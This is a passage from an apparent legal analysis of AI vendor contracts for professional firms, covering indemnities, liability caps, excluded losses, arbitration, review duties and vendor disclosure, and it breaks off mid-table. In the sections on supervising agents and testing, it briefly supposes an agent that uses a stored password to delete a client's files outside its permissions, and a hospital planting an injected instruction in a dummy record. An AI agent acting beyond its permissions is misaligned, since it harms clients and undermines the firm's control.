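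A likelier explanation is that copyright owners sue AI companies anyway. A vendor that takes over a customer's defence also controls a case that might set a damaging precedent for its whole business. It would gain no such advantage from defending a tax adviser accused of negligence. The vendor would have to defend professional work it did not do, using a client file that the adviser may have no right to share.

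Vendors can also argue that infringement stems from the developer's choice of training data, while professional losses stem from the firm's decisions about what to ask, whether to trust the answer and what advice to give. Firms can reply that the vendor chose the model and decides when to update it. Pandit and colleagues similarly criticise consumer terms for leaving users responsible for harmful output even though the provider controls how the model was trained and configured. Since both sides contribute to both kinds of loss, an indemnity for errors could exclude the part of a claim that the customer caused, as the copyright indemnities already do.

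A better reason is that users can check for some errors more easily than for copyright infringement. Cohen (2026) points out in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that users have no feasible, general way to tell whether output infringes copyright. They would have to compare it with works they have never seen. A lawyer can look up a cited judgment in minutes, so it is reasonable to leave the risk of an invented case with the firm. The argument is much weaker for omissions. A doctor would have to read all 600 pages of a medical record to be sure that a summary had left nothing out, so the summary would save no time.

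Vendors may also say that they cannot price the losses. American copyright law gives them some guide, because owners of registered works can claim set damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 for wilful infringement, instead of proving their actual losses. Negligence has no such tariff. To price cover for errors, a vendor would have to estimate something like this:

expected yearly cost = N × e × m × c × L

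Here N is the number of answers a firm uses in a year, e is the share that contain a serious error, m is the share of those errors that the firm misses, c is the share of missed errors that lead to a successful claim, and L is the average payment. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm uses 100,000 answers a year and 2% contain a serious error. If the firm misses 1% of those errors, 20 get through. If 5% of those lead to a successful claim, the vendor should expect one claim a year, which at an average payment of £200,000 costs it £200,000. If the firm misses 5% of errors instead, the expected cost rises to £1 million. The vendor can measure e, but m depends on how carefully the firm checks the answers, and L depends on its clients' affairs.

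Having many customers would not protect the vendor from errors that affect many of them at once. With 500 such firms, it would expect 500 claims a year. If the claims were independent, the total would stay between about 455 and 545 in 19 years out of 20. But a faulty update could reach all 500 firms in the same week and produce hundreds of extra claims.

This is a difficulty, but vendors accepted a similar one when they indemnified customers against copyright claims. A single ruling that a model's training was unlawful could affect every customer at once, yet Microsoft and OpenAI offered their indemnities in 2023, before American courts had decided whether training generative models on copyrighted works was lawful. A vendor could also limit its exposure to errors by capping its liability per claim and per year, and by buying insurance.

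Cover might also make firms careless, which economists call moral hazard. A firm with full cover would still worry about its reputation and its regulator, but it would have less reason to pay for a second reviewer. Sharing the cost reduces the problem. If the vendor in the example paid half of each claim, a firm that let its missed errors rise from 1% to 5% would still bear £400,000 of the extra £800,000 in claims.

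Moral hazard affects vendors too. Halving the error rate would save each firm in the example £100,000 a year, or £50 million across 500 firms. A vendor that paid half of all claims would save £25 million, which would justify a large testing budget. A vendor that pays nothing benefits only if customers notice the improvement and buy more. The current terms therefore give firms a strong reason to check output and vendors a weaker one to prevent errors.

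### Where an indemnity for errors could work

The published terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Harvey contain no indemnity for wrong output, and Treude reports none among the coding tools. Confidential negotiated contracts may contain some. Older software provides a precedent. Intuit has long promised users of TurboTax, its consumer tax program, to pay penalties and interest caused by a calculation error. The promise covers a narrow kind of mistake with a fairly predictable cost, in software that applies fixed rules.

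A professional firm has the best case for an indemnity when the vendor controls the source of an error, the firm cannot cheaply check for it, and both sides can recognise it afterwards. For example, some legal research tools tell lawyers whether a later court has overruled a decision. If such a tool marks an overruled decision as good law, the fault lies in the vendor's data or software, and a lawyer may be able to detect it only by paying for a rival service. The vendor could promise to pay half of any resulting judgment or approved settlement, up to a fixed sum, provided the firm kept a record of what the tool displayed.

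Such a clause should require the vendor to reimburse the firm without giving the vendor control of the defence. The firm's malpractice insurer will usually want to control the defence itself, and a law firm cannot freely hand a client's confidential papers to a software company.

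## Liability caps and excluded losses

A firm that proves the vendor broke a warranty still faces the liability cap and the exclusion of indirect losses. The cap is a number, so it is easier to compare across contracts, but the exclusion can reduce a claim over a model error more because it may prevent the firm from recovering what it paid its client.

### The published caps

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Harvey |
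|---|---|---|---|
| General cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Amount paid in the 12 months before the event | The greater of 12 months' fees or $250,000 |
| Breaches of data security or confidentiality | General cap | General cap, but the firm can also claim indirect losses | The greater of twice the fees or $500,000 |
| Preview or beta features | No separate limit | No liability | $100,000 |
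| Gross negligence | No exception | Lifts the cap and the exclusion of indirect losses | Lifts the cap if the law forbids limiting such liability |

The OpenAI column is based on the May 2025 agreement. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same exception for gross negligence from the 1 January 2026 version. The preview figure comes from the September 2026 edition of Harvey's service terms.

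Harvey's $250,000 minimum matters most to small and new customers. National Law Review's *Limitations of Liability* points out that a cap based on fees can leave little or no remedy if the breach comes before the customer has bought much. A firm that pays OpenAI $10,000 a month and is harmed by an error in its third month would have a cap of at most $30,000.

The cap can also depend on the date from which the twelve months are counted. OpenAI counts back from the event that caused the liability. Anthropic refers only to "the previous 12 months". Clients often discover professional mistakes years later, and if a firm had stopped using Claude two years before it claimed, Anthropic could argue that the cap was zero. A tribunal would probably reject that reading because it would turn a limit on liability into a complete exclusion. But the firm could not easily rely on the rule that courts read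 ambiguous wording against its drafter, because under Anthropic's terms neither party counts as the drafter.

Some caps also don't specify whether they apply once or to each claim. Morgan Lewis' *Take Care to Avoid Ambiguity When Using Template Liability Provisions* (2023) warns that such wording is fairly common in templates. In *Drax Energy Solutions v Wipro* (2023), an English judge read one of these clauses as a single cap, which reduced claims of about £31 million to £11.5 million. Harvey avoids this ambiguity by stating that its cap covers all claims combined.

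California's Supreme Court has described gross negligence as an extreme departure from the ordinary standard of conduct, and Ireland's has described it as missing the required standard by a significant margin. One invented citation would not qualify. A hospital would have a better case if a vendor released an update knowing that it dropped allergies from patient summaries.

Even then, Harvey's exclusion of indirect losses would still apply, because it has no exceptions. English law does not forbid businesses from limiting liability for gross negligence, so a British customer might not escape Harvey's cap either. The customer could argue that Harvey's clause gives gross negligence as an example of liability that cannot be limited.

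The caps limit the liability of firms as well as vendors, but none of them applies to the indemnities that firms give. A practice that pays OpenAI $20,000 a year can normally recover no more than $20,000 for a broken warranty, but its liability to OpenAI under its indemnity for claims about output has no cap.

### What a firm could recover

A simple rule describes the result:

recovery = min(D, C) if the vendor breached a duty, and 0 if it did not

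D is the direct loss the firm can prove, and C is the cap. Suppose a firm has paid a client $1 million, the vendor broke a warranty, and the whole payment counts as a direct loss. The table shows the most the firm could recover at three levels of annual fees.

| Annual fees | Anthropic or OpenAI | Harvey |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $250,000 |
| $200,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |

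A small practice can therefore recover 2% of its loss from a developer, while a global firm can recover all of it. Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* gives a similar example, in which fees of $100,000 limit liability to $100,000. It adds that most agreements also cap indemnities, but these three vendors do not cap their copyright indemnities.

If the vendor broke no promise and no other duty, the firm recovers nothing, however much it paid in fees. This will usually be the result, because the standard warranties seldom cover a wrong answer.

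### Is a payment to a client a direct loss?

Most claims that get this far would depend on whether D includes the money the firm paid its client. The distinction goes back to *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late and the mill stood idle. The English court allowed compensation for losses that arise naturally from a breach, and for unusual losses that both parties had in mind when they made the contract.

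English courts have traditionally read "indirect or consequential loss" to mean only unusual losses. On that reading, a loss that anyone would expect from the breach is direct, even if it reached the buyer through a third party. The buyer in *GB Gas Holdings v Accenture* (2010) was in a position close to that of a professional firm. British Gas's parent company claimed that faults in a billing system built by Accenture had led it to pay customers about £8 million in compensation. The Court of Appeal held that these payments would be direct losses if the company proved the faults.

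A British law firm could make the same argument against Harvey. A company that sells research tools to lawyers knows that a false answer may lead a lawyer to give bad advice and then have to compensate the client. Harvey would point to its list of excluded losses, which ends with "other economic loss". But the list follows the word "including", and English courts have often treated such lists as examples of indirect loss only. In *Ferryways v Associated British Ports* (2008), the list included the customer's liabilities to other parties, but the High Court held that the clause did not exclude direct ones.

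The firm's argument is good but could fail. In *Star Polaris v HHIC-Phil* (2016), the High Court gave "consequential" a wider meaning because of the rest of that contract. Irish law governs Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts with British and EU customers. Irish courts also start from *Hadley* and treat English decisions as persuasive but not binding.

American courts are less likely to let a firm recover compensation it pays to a client. In *Lewis Jorge Construction v Pomona Unified School District* (2004), California's Supreme Court said that general damages, its term for direct losses, flow directly and necessarily from the breach. It described special damages as "secondary or derivative losses" that arise from the parties' particular circumstances. A vendor would argue that compensation to a client is derivative because it depends on the firm's separate contract with that client. *Spec's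 Family Partners v First Data* (2019) supports this view. After hackers stole card details from a chain of liquor stores, its payment processor tried to pass on charges from the card companies. A federal appeals court treated the charges as consequential losses, which the contract excluded.

The firm's best reply under American law is that it bought the tool specifically to do client work. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in *Biotronik v Conor Medsystems* (2014), treating a distributor's lost resale profits as direct damages because the agreement existed to enable resale. But a distributor's resales are more closely tied to its supply agreement than a law firm's negligence liability is to its contract with an AI vendor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Harvey also list lost profits among the losses they exclude.

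If the firm loses the argument, the damages it can recover may shrink to the difference in value between the service it paid for and the service it got. That could be a few thousand dollars of subscription fees, even if the cap is $2 million. Fees lost because the client left are even harder to recover, since they are the firm's own lost profits.

AI agents make the exclusion more important because they can do damage without producing any advice. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that many technology contracts exclude the harms a defective agent is most likely to cause. Lists of excluded losses typically include lost data, so if a consultancy's agent deletes a client's files, the contract may exclude that loss by name.

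A firm can negotiate a clause stating that sums it has to pay clients because of the vendor's breach, and reasonable legal costs, count as direct losses. It should ask for this before it asks for a higher cap.

### How a cap changes the vendor's incentives

Under a liability cap, a vendor pays for small losses in full but for only part of large ones. Suppose 1,000 firms each pay a vendor $50,000 a year. Each year there is a 2% chance of a serious flaw that would cost 100 of the firms $2 million each. Spending $400,000 a year on extra testing would cut that chance to 1%. For simplicity, assume that the flaw would breach the contract and that all the losses are direct.

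The testing would save the firms an expected $2 million a year (1% of $200 million), five times its $400,000 cost. But if liability is capped at twelve months' fees, the vendor would pay only $5 million after a disaster. Halving the risk would then save it an expected $50,000 a year, too little to justify the testing on liability alone. With Harvey's minimum cap of $250,000 per firm, the vendor would save $250,000 a year, which is still less than the testing costs. The cap would have to reach $400,000 per firm, or eight times the annual fees, for the vendor to break even.

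If the flaw had cost each firm only $20,000, the cap would have made no difference. The problem is therefore worst for rare, costly failures.

Vendors also want to keep their customers. In the example, the testing would be worthwhile if a disaster also cost the vendor at least $35 million in future profit. A widely reported failure might cost that much, so reputation could be a stronger incentive than the contract.

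### The vendors' case for a cap

The vendor in this example earns $50 million a year from the 1,000 firms. If one flaw cost every firm $2 million, uncapped liability would be $2 billion, or 40 years of that revenue. A cap of twelve months' fees would limit this to one year's revenue. Adding a floor of $250,000 per firm would raise the limit to five years' revenue, so Harvey's floor is a substantial promise if Harvey has many small customers.

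Other software carries the same danger. *Risk, Reimagined* (Stanton, 2025) begins with the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty software update crashed millions of computers in July 2024. Early estimates put the total damage above $5 billion. Delta Air Lines alone claimed more than $500 million, but CrowdStrike said that its contract limited its liability to Delta to "the single millions". In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta proceed with a gross negligence claim, one of the few ways around such a cap.

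Vendors also argue that unlimited liability would raise prices. A lawyer Stanton interviewed said that a seller with unlimited liability would have to charge so much that the deal would probably not happen. A small practice may prefer a cheap tool with little protection to one it cannot afford. Morgan Lewis adds that open-ended liability is especially hard to reconcile with the fees when the damage appears long after delivery.

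The arguments against unlimited liability are convincing, since a promise that would bankrupt the vendor is worth little to its customers, but they do not justify setting the limit at one year's fees. Fees reflect how much a firm uses a tool, and a single inexpensive query can contribute to a large loss. A vendor could offer each firm a higher cap and separately limit its total payments to all firms for any one flaw. The total limit would protect the vendor from simultaneous claims, while the higher cap would give firms better cover for isolated ones.

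Customers' lawyers draw the opposite conclusion from the same risk. In Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use ‘requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation’*, Luke Scanlon argues that banks and insurers may need enhanced protection because an AI failure could be systemic. The vendor can test for a flaw that affects every customer, which the customers themselves cannot prevent. That is a reason to leave the vendor with enough liability to make testing worthwhile, even if it can't cover the whole loss.

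### What negotiation achieves

Negotiators often settle a dispute over the cap by adding a higher limit for particular risks, known as a super cap. Stanton, who interviewed a dozen practitioners, reports that the vendor usually proposes a general cap, the customer asks for unlimited liability for certain risks, and the vendor offers a super cap instead. In one of her illustrations, the general cap is one year's fees and the limit for data security failures is four times that amount. Harvey's published terms already contain a super cap, which is unusual for a first draft.

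Surveys confirm that one year's fees is the normal starting point, but they differ on how often customers get more.

| | Legal Evolution (2022) | Common Paper (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Vendors' forms and negotiated agreements | Software contracts on Common Paper's standard form |
| General cap | Between 12 months' fees and a higher amount tied to fees | One times the fees in 96% |
| Super caps | Over 6% of vendors' forms and over 32% of negotiated agreements | 6.9% |
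| Unlimited liability for some claims | No comparable figure | 10.2%, up from 1.1% a year earlier |

Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) advises customers not to pursue unlimited liability except in extraordinary circumstances. Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) draws on about 16,000 signed agreements, though these include confidentiality agreements as well as software contracts. Its figure for super caps may be lower because of the kind of customer that uses a free standard form, since a large firm with its own lawyers would probably negotiate harder.

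Neither survey shows that customers are winning higher caps for wrong answers. The super caps mostly cover data, and the growth in unlimited liability is mainly for extreme conduct such as fraud. Common Paper finds that vendors are adding new wording that makes the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of output. Morgan Lewis suggests keeping ordinary defects in AI-generated work under the general cap and setting higher caps for risks such as data protection.

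The best public example of a negotiated deal with an AI developer is OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers. The government removed the arbitration clause and obtained exceptions to the cap for fraud and for death or injury caused by negligence. The cap stayed at the standard twelve months' payments, though an individual agency could have negotiated a higher figure in its order form. If a buyer of that size accepted the standard amount, a mid-sized accounting practice is unlikely to get much more.

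There is otherwise very little evidence about AI contracts with professional firms, and TermScout's 88% figure counts caps, not their size. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that terms specific to AI were rare. Companies file contracts publicly mainly when securities law requires it, so the search would miss most purchases by law firms and medical practices.

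### When courts refuse to enforce a cap

English courts can strike down some caps under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. A business cannot exclude or limit liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. For other losses, a cap in a company's written standard terms must be reasonable, and the company relying on it must prove that it is. The court considers the parties' bargaining power and, for a fixed limit, whether the company had the resources or insurance to pay more.

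A court might refuse to enforce a liability cap that it considers unreasonable. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers* (1996), faulty software overstated the local population, so the council set a local tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The supplier's standard terms limited its liability to £100,000, although it had £50 million of insurance. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable and the Court of Appeal agreed, though it reduced the damages. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap equal to the contract price because both companies were experienced and had negotiated. A sole practitioner who clicked "accept" has a better chance of defeating a cap than a large law firm, which looks more like the customer in *Watford*.

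Many British firms may be unable to use the Act against an AI vendor. Anthropic and OpenAI choose Irish law in their contracts with these firms, which normally takes a contract outside the Act unless the vendor imposed that choice mainly to evade it. Irish law has no equivalent general test for caps in service contracts between businesses. Harvey chooses English law, but under section 27 the Act's main controls do not apply if English law governs only because the parties chose it. Without that choice, the law of the supplier's home country would usually govern, and Harvey is American. To rely on those controls, a firm would have to show a closer connection to the UK, for example that a British branch of Harvey supplied the service.

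The rule on death and injury may also help hospitals less than it appears to. The Court of Appeal held in *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987) that the rule protects victims, not businesses deciding between themselves who will pay the compensation. A vendor could therefore argue that it can still cap what it repays a hospital that has compensated a patient.

In the United States, a court can refuse to enforce a clause that is unconscionable. This generally requires both an unfair process, such as hidden terms that the customer had no chance to negotiate, and an unfairly one-sided result. Businesses seldom succeed with this argument. Stanton cites an Ohio court's view that a commercial claimant faces a higher standard than an ordinary consumer, and in *Food Safety Net Services v Eco Safe Systems* (2012) a California court enforced a laboratory's limit on liability for allegedly faulty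 testing. A small practice would want to cite *A & M Produce v FMC* (1982), in which a farming company won after a tomato-sorting machine failed and the manufacturer relied on small print that the company had not negotiated.

California also bars companies from limiting damages for wilfully injuring another, as its Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v VanLaw Food Products* (2025). They can still limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract, so to recover more than the cap, a firm would need evidence that the vendor did much more than supply a bad answer.

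### Private arbitration

A firm will usually have to test these arguments before an arbitrator. Anthropic sends British and European customers to a sole arbitrator in Dublin, and others to San Francisco. OpenAI first requires up to 60 days of informal discussion, and whoever starts the arbitration pays the filing fees. Harvey uses London or San Francisco, with three arbitrators for disputes of more than $250,000. When the cap is $20,000, legal costs could easily exceed anything the firm might win.

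Anthropic and OpenAI also prohibit class actions, in which many customers would claim together and share the costs. OpenAI's agreement allows its arbitration provider to group similar claims in batches of up to 50 if at least 25 claimants have the same or similar lawyers and file within 90 days of each other. To meet these conditions, firms affected by the same flaw would first have to find one another.

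Arbitrators do not normally publish their decisions, and their rulings do not bind later tribunals. One arbitrator could decide that compensation paid to a client is a direct loss, and the next firm would have to argue the point again without knowing about that decision. Appeals are rare because American courts will not usually overturn an award for a mistake of law, and the rules that Harvey uses in London waive the right to appeal on that ground. Some awards become public when a party asks a court to enforce or cancel them.

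OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers has the same exclusion and cap that OpenAI uses for professional firms, but it replaces arbitration with the federal procedure for contract disputes. A public tribunal could therefore also end up interpreting those terms.

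## Safety duties and transparency: what vendors require of firms and what firms can require of vendors

A firm that can recover little of its loss after an error needs to prevent errors, so it has to know how well the tool performs and when the tool changes. The vendors' terms require firms to check output, supervise AI agents and warn users. The vendors promise much less information in return, and nearly all of it concerns data security.

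### What vendors require of firms

Anthropic leaves the customer to judge whether output suits the customer's purpose and whether a person should review it before it is used. The customer must also warn its users that output may be false. If an accounting practice builds a tax assistant on Claude, those users are its own staff. Anthropic does not prescribe wording for the warning, so a notice on the login screen would probably be enough.

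Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* (2026), the contract for an AI coding agent, backs the same duty to review output with a disclaimer of liability for whatever follows from a customer's "acceptance of or failure to review Output". A consultancy that carefully reviewed faulty code and accepted it therefore has no stronger claim against Cognition than one that never reviewed it.

The developers' usage policies contain more detailed rules for legal, medical and financial work. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" certain recommendations before they reach an individual who might rely on them. The reviewer must have authority to change the recommendation and must hold a licence if the law requires one for that work. The firm must also tell the individual that AI helped to produce the advice, though it need not name the model. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic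 API Usage Policy* dates the current version of Anthropic's policy to 12 November 2026.

These rules depend on who receives the advice and on how close the output is to the final recommendation. The table applies them to some ordinary tasks.

| Task | Do the review and disclosure rules apply? |
|---|---|
| A solicitor sends a client a letter of advice on her divorce that Claude drafted | Yes |
| The solicitor has Claude summarise the case law, then writes the advice | Probably not, because Anthropic exempts internal research and summaries |
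| An accountant has Claude prepare a person's tax return | Yes |
| A doctor asks Claude whether to change a patient's dose | Yes, if the answer becomes the recommendation |
| A doctor has Claude explain a diagnosis that the patient already has | No, unless the explanation adds a new recommendation |
| A consultancy has Claude analyse a company's supply chain | No, because it advises no individual |

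Most professional drafting falls between the first two rows. A lawyer may keep three paragraphs of a letter Claude drafted and rewrite the rest, and the policy does not specify how much rewriting turns a recommendation into internal drafting. A firm that wants to be safe will disclose in both cases.

An earlier version of the requirements was narrower. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* said that they applied only to consumer-facing output, not to dealings between businesses. A law firm could therefore argue that it was exempt because its lawyers stood between the model and the consumer. That argument is very difficult to make under the current rules, which apply to anyone who uses Claude to make such a recommendation.

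OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are shorter and vaguer. Customers may not build or offer AI tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", but OpenAI does not define appropriate involvement. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes an older version that prohibited the "provision of tailored advice" itself. The newer wording is aimed more at a firm that gives its clients a chatbot than at a lawyer who drafts with ChatGPT and checks the result.

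A competent professional would review important output anyway, so the review rules add little to daily work. They matter more when something goes wrong. Suppose an unqualified assistant sends out a tax return that Claude prepared, and the client sues both the practice and Anthropic. Because the practice broke the usage policy, it must indemnify Anthropic against the client's claim, with no cap. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement, a customer that breaks the usage policies loses its protection against claims for indirect losses, although the general cap still applies to OpenAI's own claim for damages. OpenAI keeps that protection when its model gives a wrong answer, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent. Bloomberg Government describes the developers' disclaimers as a way of shifting the liability burden to users, and these clauses contribute to that shift.

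### Stricter terms for healthcare

American hospitals that want to put patients' records into OpenAI's products need a separate agreement. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's Healthcare Addendum requires the customer to test the service for accuracy in its own uses, which OpenAI does not itself promise to do. The customer must also let only trained and licensed people use the service for healthcare work. If it passes output to another healthcare organisation, it must disclose the output's limitations. It may not present the output as a human's work.

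In return, OpenAI raises its cap for liability under the addendum to $1 million or three times the annual fees, whichever is greater. The higher cap will seldom help a hospital recover losses from a wrong answer, because OpenAI's duties in the addendum concern handling patients' data, and it disclaims responsibility for any advice, diagnosis or treatment. A hospital should check whether it signed this version of the addendum or a later one.

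OpenAI's service terms of November 2026 also bar clinicians from relying "primarily or solely" on output from ChatGPT for Healthcare when making decisions about a patient, and from using it to analyse medical images or signals such as electrocardiograms. These conditions closely follow the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts some software for clinicians from American medical device regulation. To qualify, the software must not analyse such images or signals, and clinicians must be able to review the basis of its recommendations so that they do not rely primarily on them.

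The duty of review is therefore probably also meant to keep the product outside the rules for medical devices. Those rules can require a manufacturer to show that a device is safe and effective, and to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. In the same service terms, OpenAI says it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating patients. A hospital that used ChatGPT to suggest treatments would find it hard to complain that the product was unfit for that purpose.

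### Supervising agents

OpenAI's service terms now cover "dots", its personal agents, and related features. The user decides what access and authority to give an agent and is responsible for its actions and transactions. The user must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions and messages. Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring that their agents comply with its usage policy, including when the agents work through a browser or another connected system.

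Reviewing every action would often defeat the purpose of the agent. If a consultancy's agent takes 400 steps a day and a person needs two minutes to check each, the review takes more than 13 hours. "Appropriate" oversight must therefore allow less than full review. The consultancy could let the agent read files and prepare drafts without review, but require a person's approval before it sends a message, deletes data or spends money. If ten of the 400 steps need approval, the review takes 20 minutes.

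OpenAI prohibits automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and it lists legal, medical and financial matters among those areas. The prohibition covers submissions and transactions that materially affect someone's rights or other important interests. A law firm therefore could not let an agent file a court defence without human review, even if the agent had performed well in the past.

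An agent may exceed the limits that a firm set, for example by finding a stored password and using it to delete a client's files. OpenAI's terms make the user responsible for an agent's actions, with no exception for cases where the firm gave clear instructions, reviewed what it reasonably could, and the agent still ignored them. The vendor trained the agent and is better placed to prevent this. A firm with bargaining power could ask the vendor to promise that the agent will not act outside the permissions the firm has set. This is easier to test than a promise of correct answers, because a log will usually show whether the agent exceeded its permissions.

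### What vendors disclose in return

To do all this checking well, a firm might ask its vendor for test results, notice of model changes, incident reports, a list of known failures and a right to inspect. Harvey addresses these requests mostly in its *Security Addendum* (2025) and *Data Processing Addendum* (2025). OpenAI addresses them in its services agreement, its Healthcare Addendum and its *Data Processing Addendum*.

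| Request | OpenAI | Harvey |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | A yearly copy of an audit report on security controls | Security audit reports and summaries of attempts to break into the system |
| Notice of model changes | Only if an update materially reduces functionality | None, though most changes to the terms need 15 days' notice |
| Incident reports | Incidents involving patients' data, for customers with the Healthcare Addendum | Breaches affecting the customer's data, within 48 hours |
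| Known failures | A general warning that output may be inaccurate | A general warning that output may contain errors |
| Inspection | Once a year, to confirm how OpenAI processes personal data | Documents, and up to 100 security questions a year |

Anthropic's commercial terms contain none of the five, although they incorporate a separate addendum on personal data.

Neither company promises its customers any measurement of accuracy. OpenAI's usage policies say that it publishes what its systems can and cannot do, but customers cannot enforce that statement because it describes the company's usual practice and is not a promise. Developers also release long reports on new models, but these cover only the model. A legal research product adds a database, a search system and its own instructions, any of which can cause an error.

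A firm can run its own tests, within limits. OpenAI allows customers to evaluate and benchmark its models but prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", a term it does not define. Asking a model 300 tax questions and marking the answers is plainly allowed. A hospital that hid a malicious instruction in a dummy patient record to see whether the model obeyed it might breach that prohibition, and should get written consent first. Cognition forbids customers from publishing benchmarks or information about its product's performance, so a firm that found a high error rate could not publicly warn others.

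This makes testing needlessly time-consuming. If two lawyers each spend ten minutes marking each of 300 answers, one test takes 100 hours. Ten firms that cannot share their results will spend 1,000 hours learning much the same thing. The vendor could pay for one independent test and give all its customers the results. Harvey already does this for security. Its summaries of penetration tests, in which outside specialists try to break into the system, list the testers, dates, scope, method and main findings. A firm could ask for a summary of accuracy tests that includes the same details.

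*Notice of model changes.* According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's current agreement still gives customers a short window to leave after a notice of reduced functionality, and a customer that uses it must give thirty days' notice. The clause works when a feature disappears, but it works badly when a new model writes faster and misreads tax tables more often, because OpenAI could say that the product has the same functions as before. Even an update that improves average accuracy can make a tool worse at one firm's work.

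Under Harvey's agreement, any new subprocessor with access to the customer's data must go through the process in the data processing addendum. A firm could therefore learn that Harvey had added a new model supplier, but not that Harvey had switched to another model from an existing supplier, which could affect the answers just as much. Firms that build their own tools on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models have more control, because they can select a particular version, and both vendors announce in advance when they will retire it.

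To avoid arguments about functionality, a workable clause could require the vendor to give notice whenever it replaces the model that produces answers, and to provide the results of the latest accuracy test on both the old and new models. The firm could then rerun its own test. The 300-question design described earlier would catch about 95% of updates that doubled the error rate from 5% to 10%.

*Incident reports.* Harvey must notify a customer within 48 hours of becoming aware of a security breach that exposes, alters or destroys the customer's data. It must then explain the nature and consequences of the breach and hire an independent forensic specialist at its own cost. But if Harvey discovered that an update had made its tool misstate limitation periods for a week, its published terms would not require it to tell the law firms that had used the tool. A warning might give those firms time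 to correct their advice before a client missed a deadline.

Anthropic asks users to report output that may be inaccurate, biased or harmful. A developer that receives such reports from many customers may learn of a recurring problem long before any one firm could see it.

Vendors reasonably worry that an error notice could become evidence against them. Harvey's terms address this for security breaches by stating that its notices are not an acknowledgement of fault. The same wording would work for notices about accuracy errors. The parties would also need a threshold, since neither side wants a notice about every wrong answer. They could limit the duty to faults that the vendor has reproduced, that affect a defined function and that could change professional advice.

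*Known failures.* Software companies commonly publish lists of known bugs, but a general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't help a firm decide what to check. A radiology practice would check summaries differently if it knew that its summarising tool tended to drop the second of two similar findings. Harvey ranks security weaknesses by severity and commits to addressing critical ones within 7 days, high-severity ones within 30 and medium-severity ones within 90. Output errors are harder to fix by a deadline because correcting one can cause another. Vendors would find it easier to meet a deadline for telling customers about an error than one for fixing it.

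Vendors may resist listing a model's known failures because the list also helps competitors and claimants. Although the list can help the firm, a firm that was warned about errors in limitation periods and then failed to check one would have a weaker defence against its client and a weaker claim against the vendor.

OpenAI allows a customer to inspect only as far as necessary to confirm that OpenAI is processing data as agreed, and may offer a summary of its audit reports instead where the law permits. Harvey allows audits of its data processing "to the extent required by Data Protection Law". A firm could not use either right to examine why a tool had invented a court judgment. Records of the firm's own prompts and the tool's answers would be more useful for this, but their availability depends on the data-use clauses.

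A right to inspect a developer's offices would be of little use to most firms, because they could not interpret a model's internal workings. They would do better with a right to have an independent expert rerun the disputed question on the same version of the product. Keeping that version available for a fixed period would cost the vendor money, so the firm should expect to limit the right to errors that have caused a substantial loss.

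The words "to the extent required" help explain the pattern in the table. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to allow audits and to report breaches without undue delay. US health privacy law also requires companies that handle patients' data for a hospital to report breaches. The vendors' most detailed disclosure duties are largely ones that statutes already impose. Customers obtained some of the rest by insisting on independent security audits over many years, which suggests that private demand can also produce transparency, but slowly.

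### Why an application vendor cannot pass on what it does not have

Suppose a law firm asks an application vendor to promise 30 days' notice of every change to the model behind its product. The vendor buys that model from a developer whose standard terms don't require notice of most updates. If the vendor agrees and the developer then changes the model without notice, the vendor will have broken its promise through no fault of its own. A careful vendor will refuse, because agreeing would make it liable whenever the developer failed to tell it about a change in time.

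The most notice a firm can get of a model change is the notice the developer gives the vendor, minus the time the vendor needs for its own checks. If the developer gives 60 days' notice and the vendor spends 20 days testing the new model, the firm can get at most 40 days. If the developer gives no notice, the firm hears about the change after it has happened.

Even when a developer supplies information, the application vendor may not be allowed to pass it on. When OpenAI gives a customer an audit report, the report is OpenAI's confidential information, and the customer may share it only with its own affiliates, employees, contractors and agents who need to see it. An application vendor that buys on those terms cannot forward the report to the law firms that use its product. Anthropic's confidentiality clause is similar. The law firm can ask the developer directly, but it has no contract that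 entitles it to an answer.

Vendors can also pass on their suppliers' terms to the firm's disadvantage. For features that it calls "Covered AI Services", Harvey allows its suppliers to keep customers' data when they need it to provide the service, carry out safety reviews or comply with the law. This overrides Harvey's ordinary commitments. Harvey says the reason is that these features have different requirements for processing data.

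An application vendor can still test its finished product, record its own changes and report faults it discovers. It can choose a fixed version of a model where the developer offers one, and promise not to switch without notice. It can also run a standard set of questions every night, which would reveal many unannounced changes within a day. Harvey accepts responsibility for its subcontractors' performance, but a developer that never promised to explain its updates can stay silent without failing to perform. A firm should therefore ask for duties the vendor can carry out alone, and separately ask which promises the vendor has obtained from its developers. Harvey is a large buyer and may have negotiated better terms than the published ones.

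### What the certificates test

Vendors often answer a firm's request for information with an auditor's certificate. A certificate is easy to read and saves hundreds of customers from repeating the same audit, but its value depends on what the auditor examined.

| Standard | What the auditor examines | Does it measure wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
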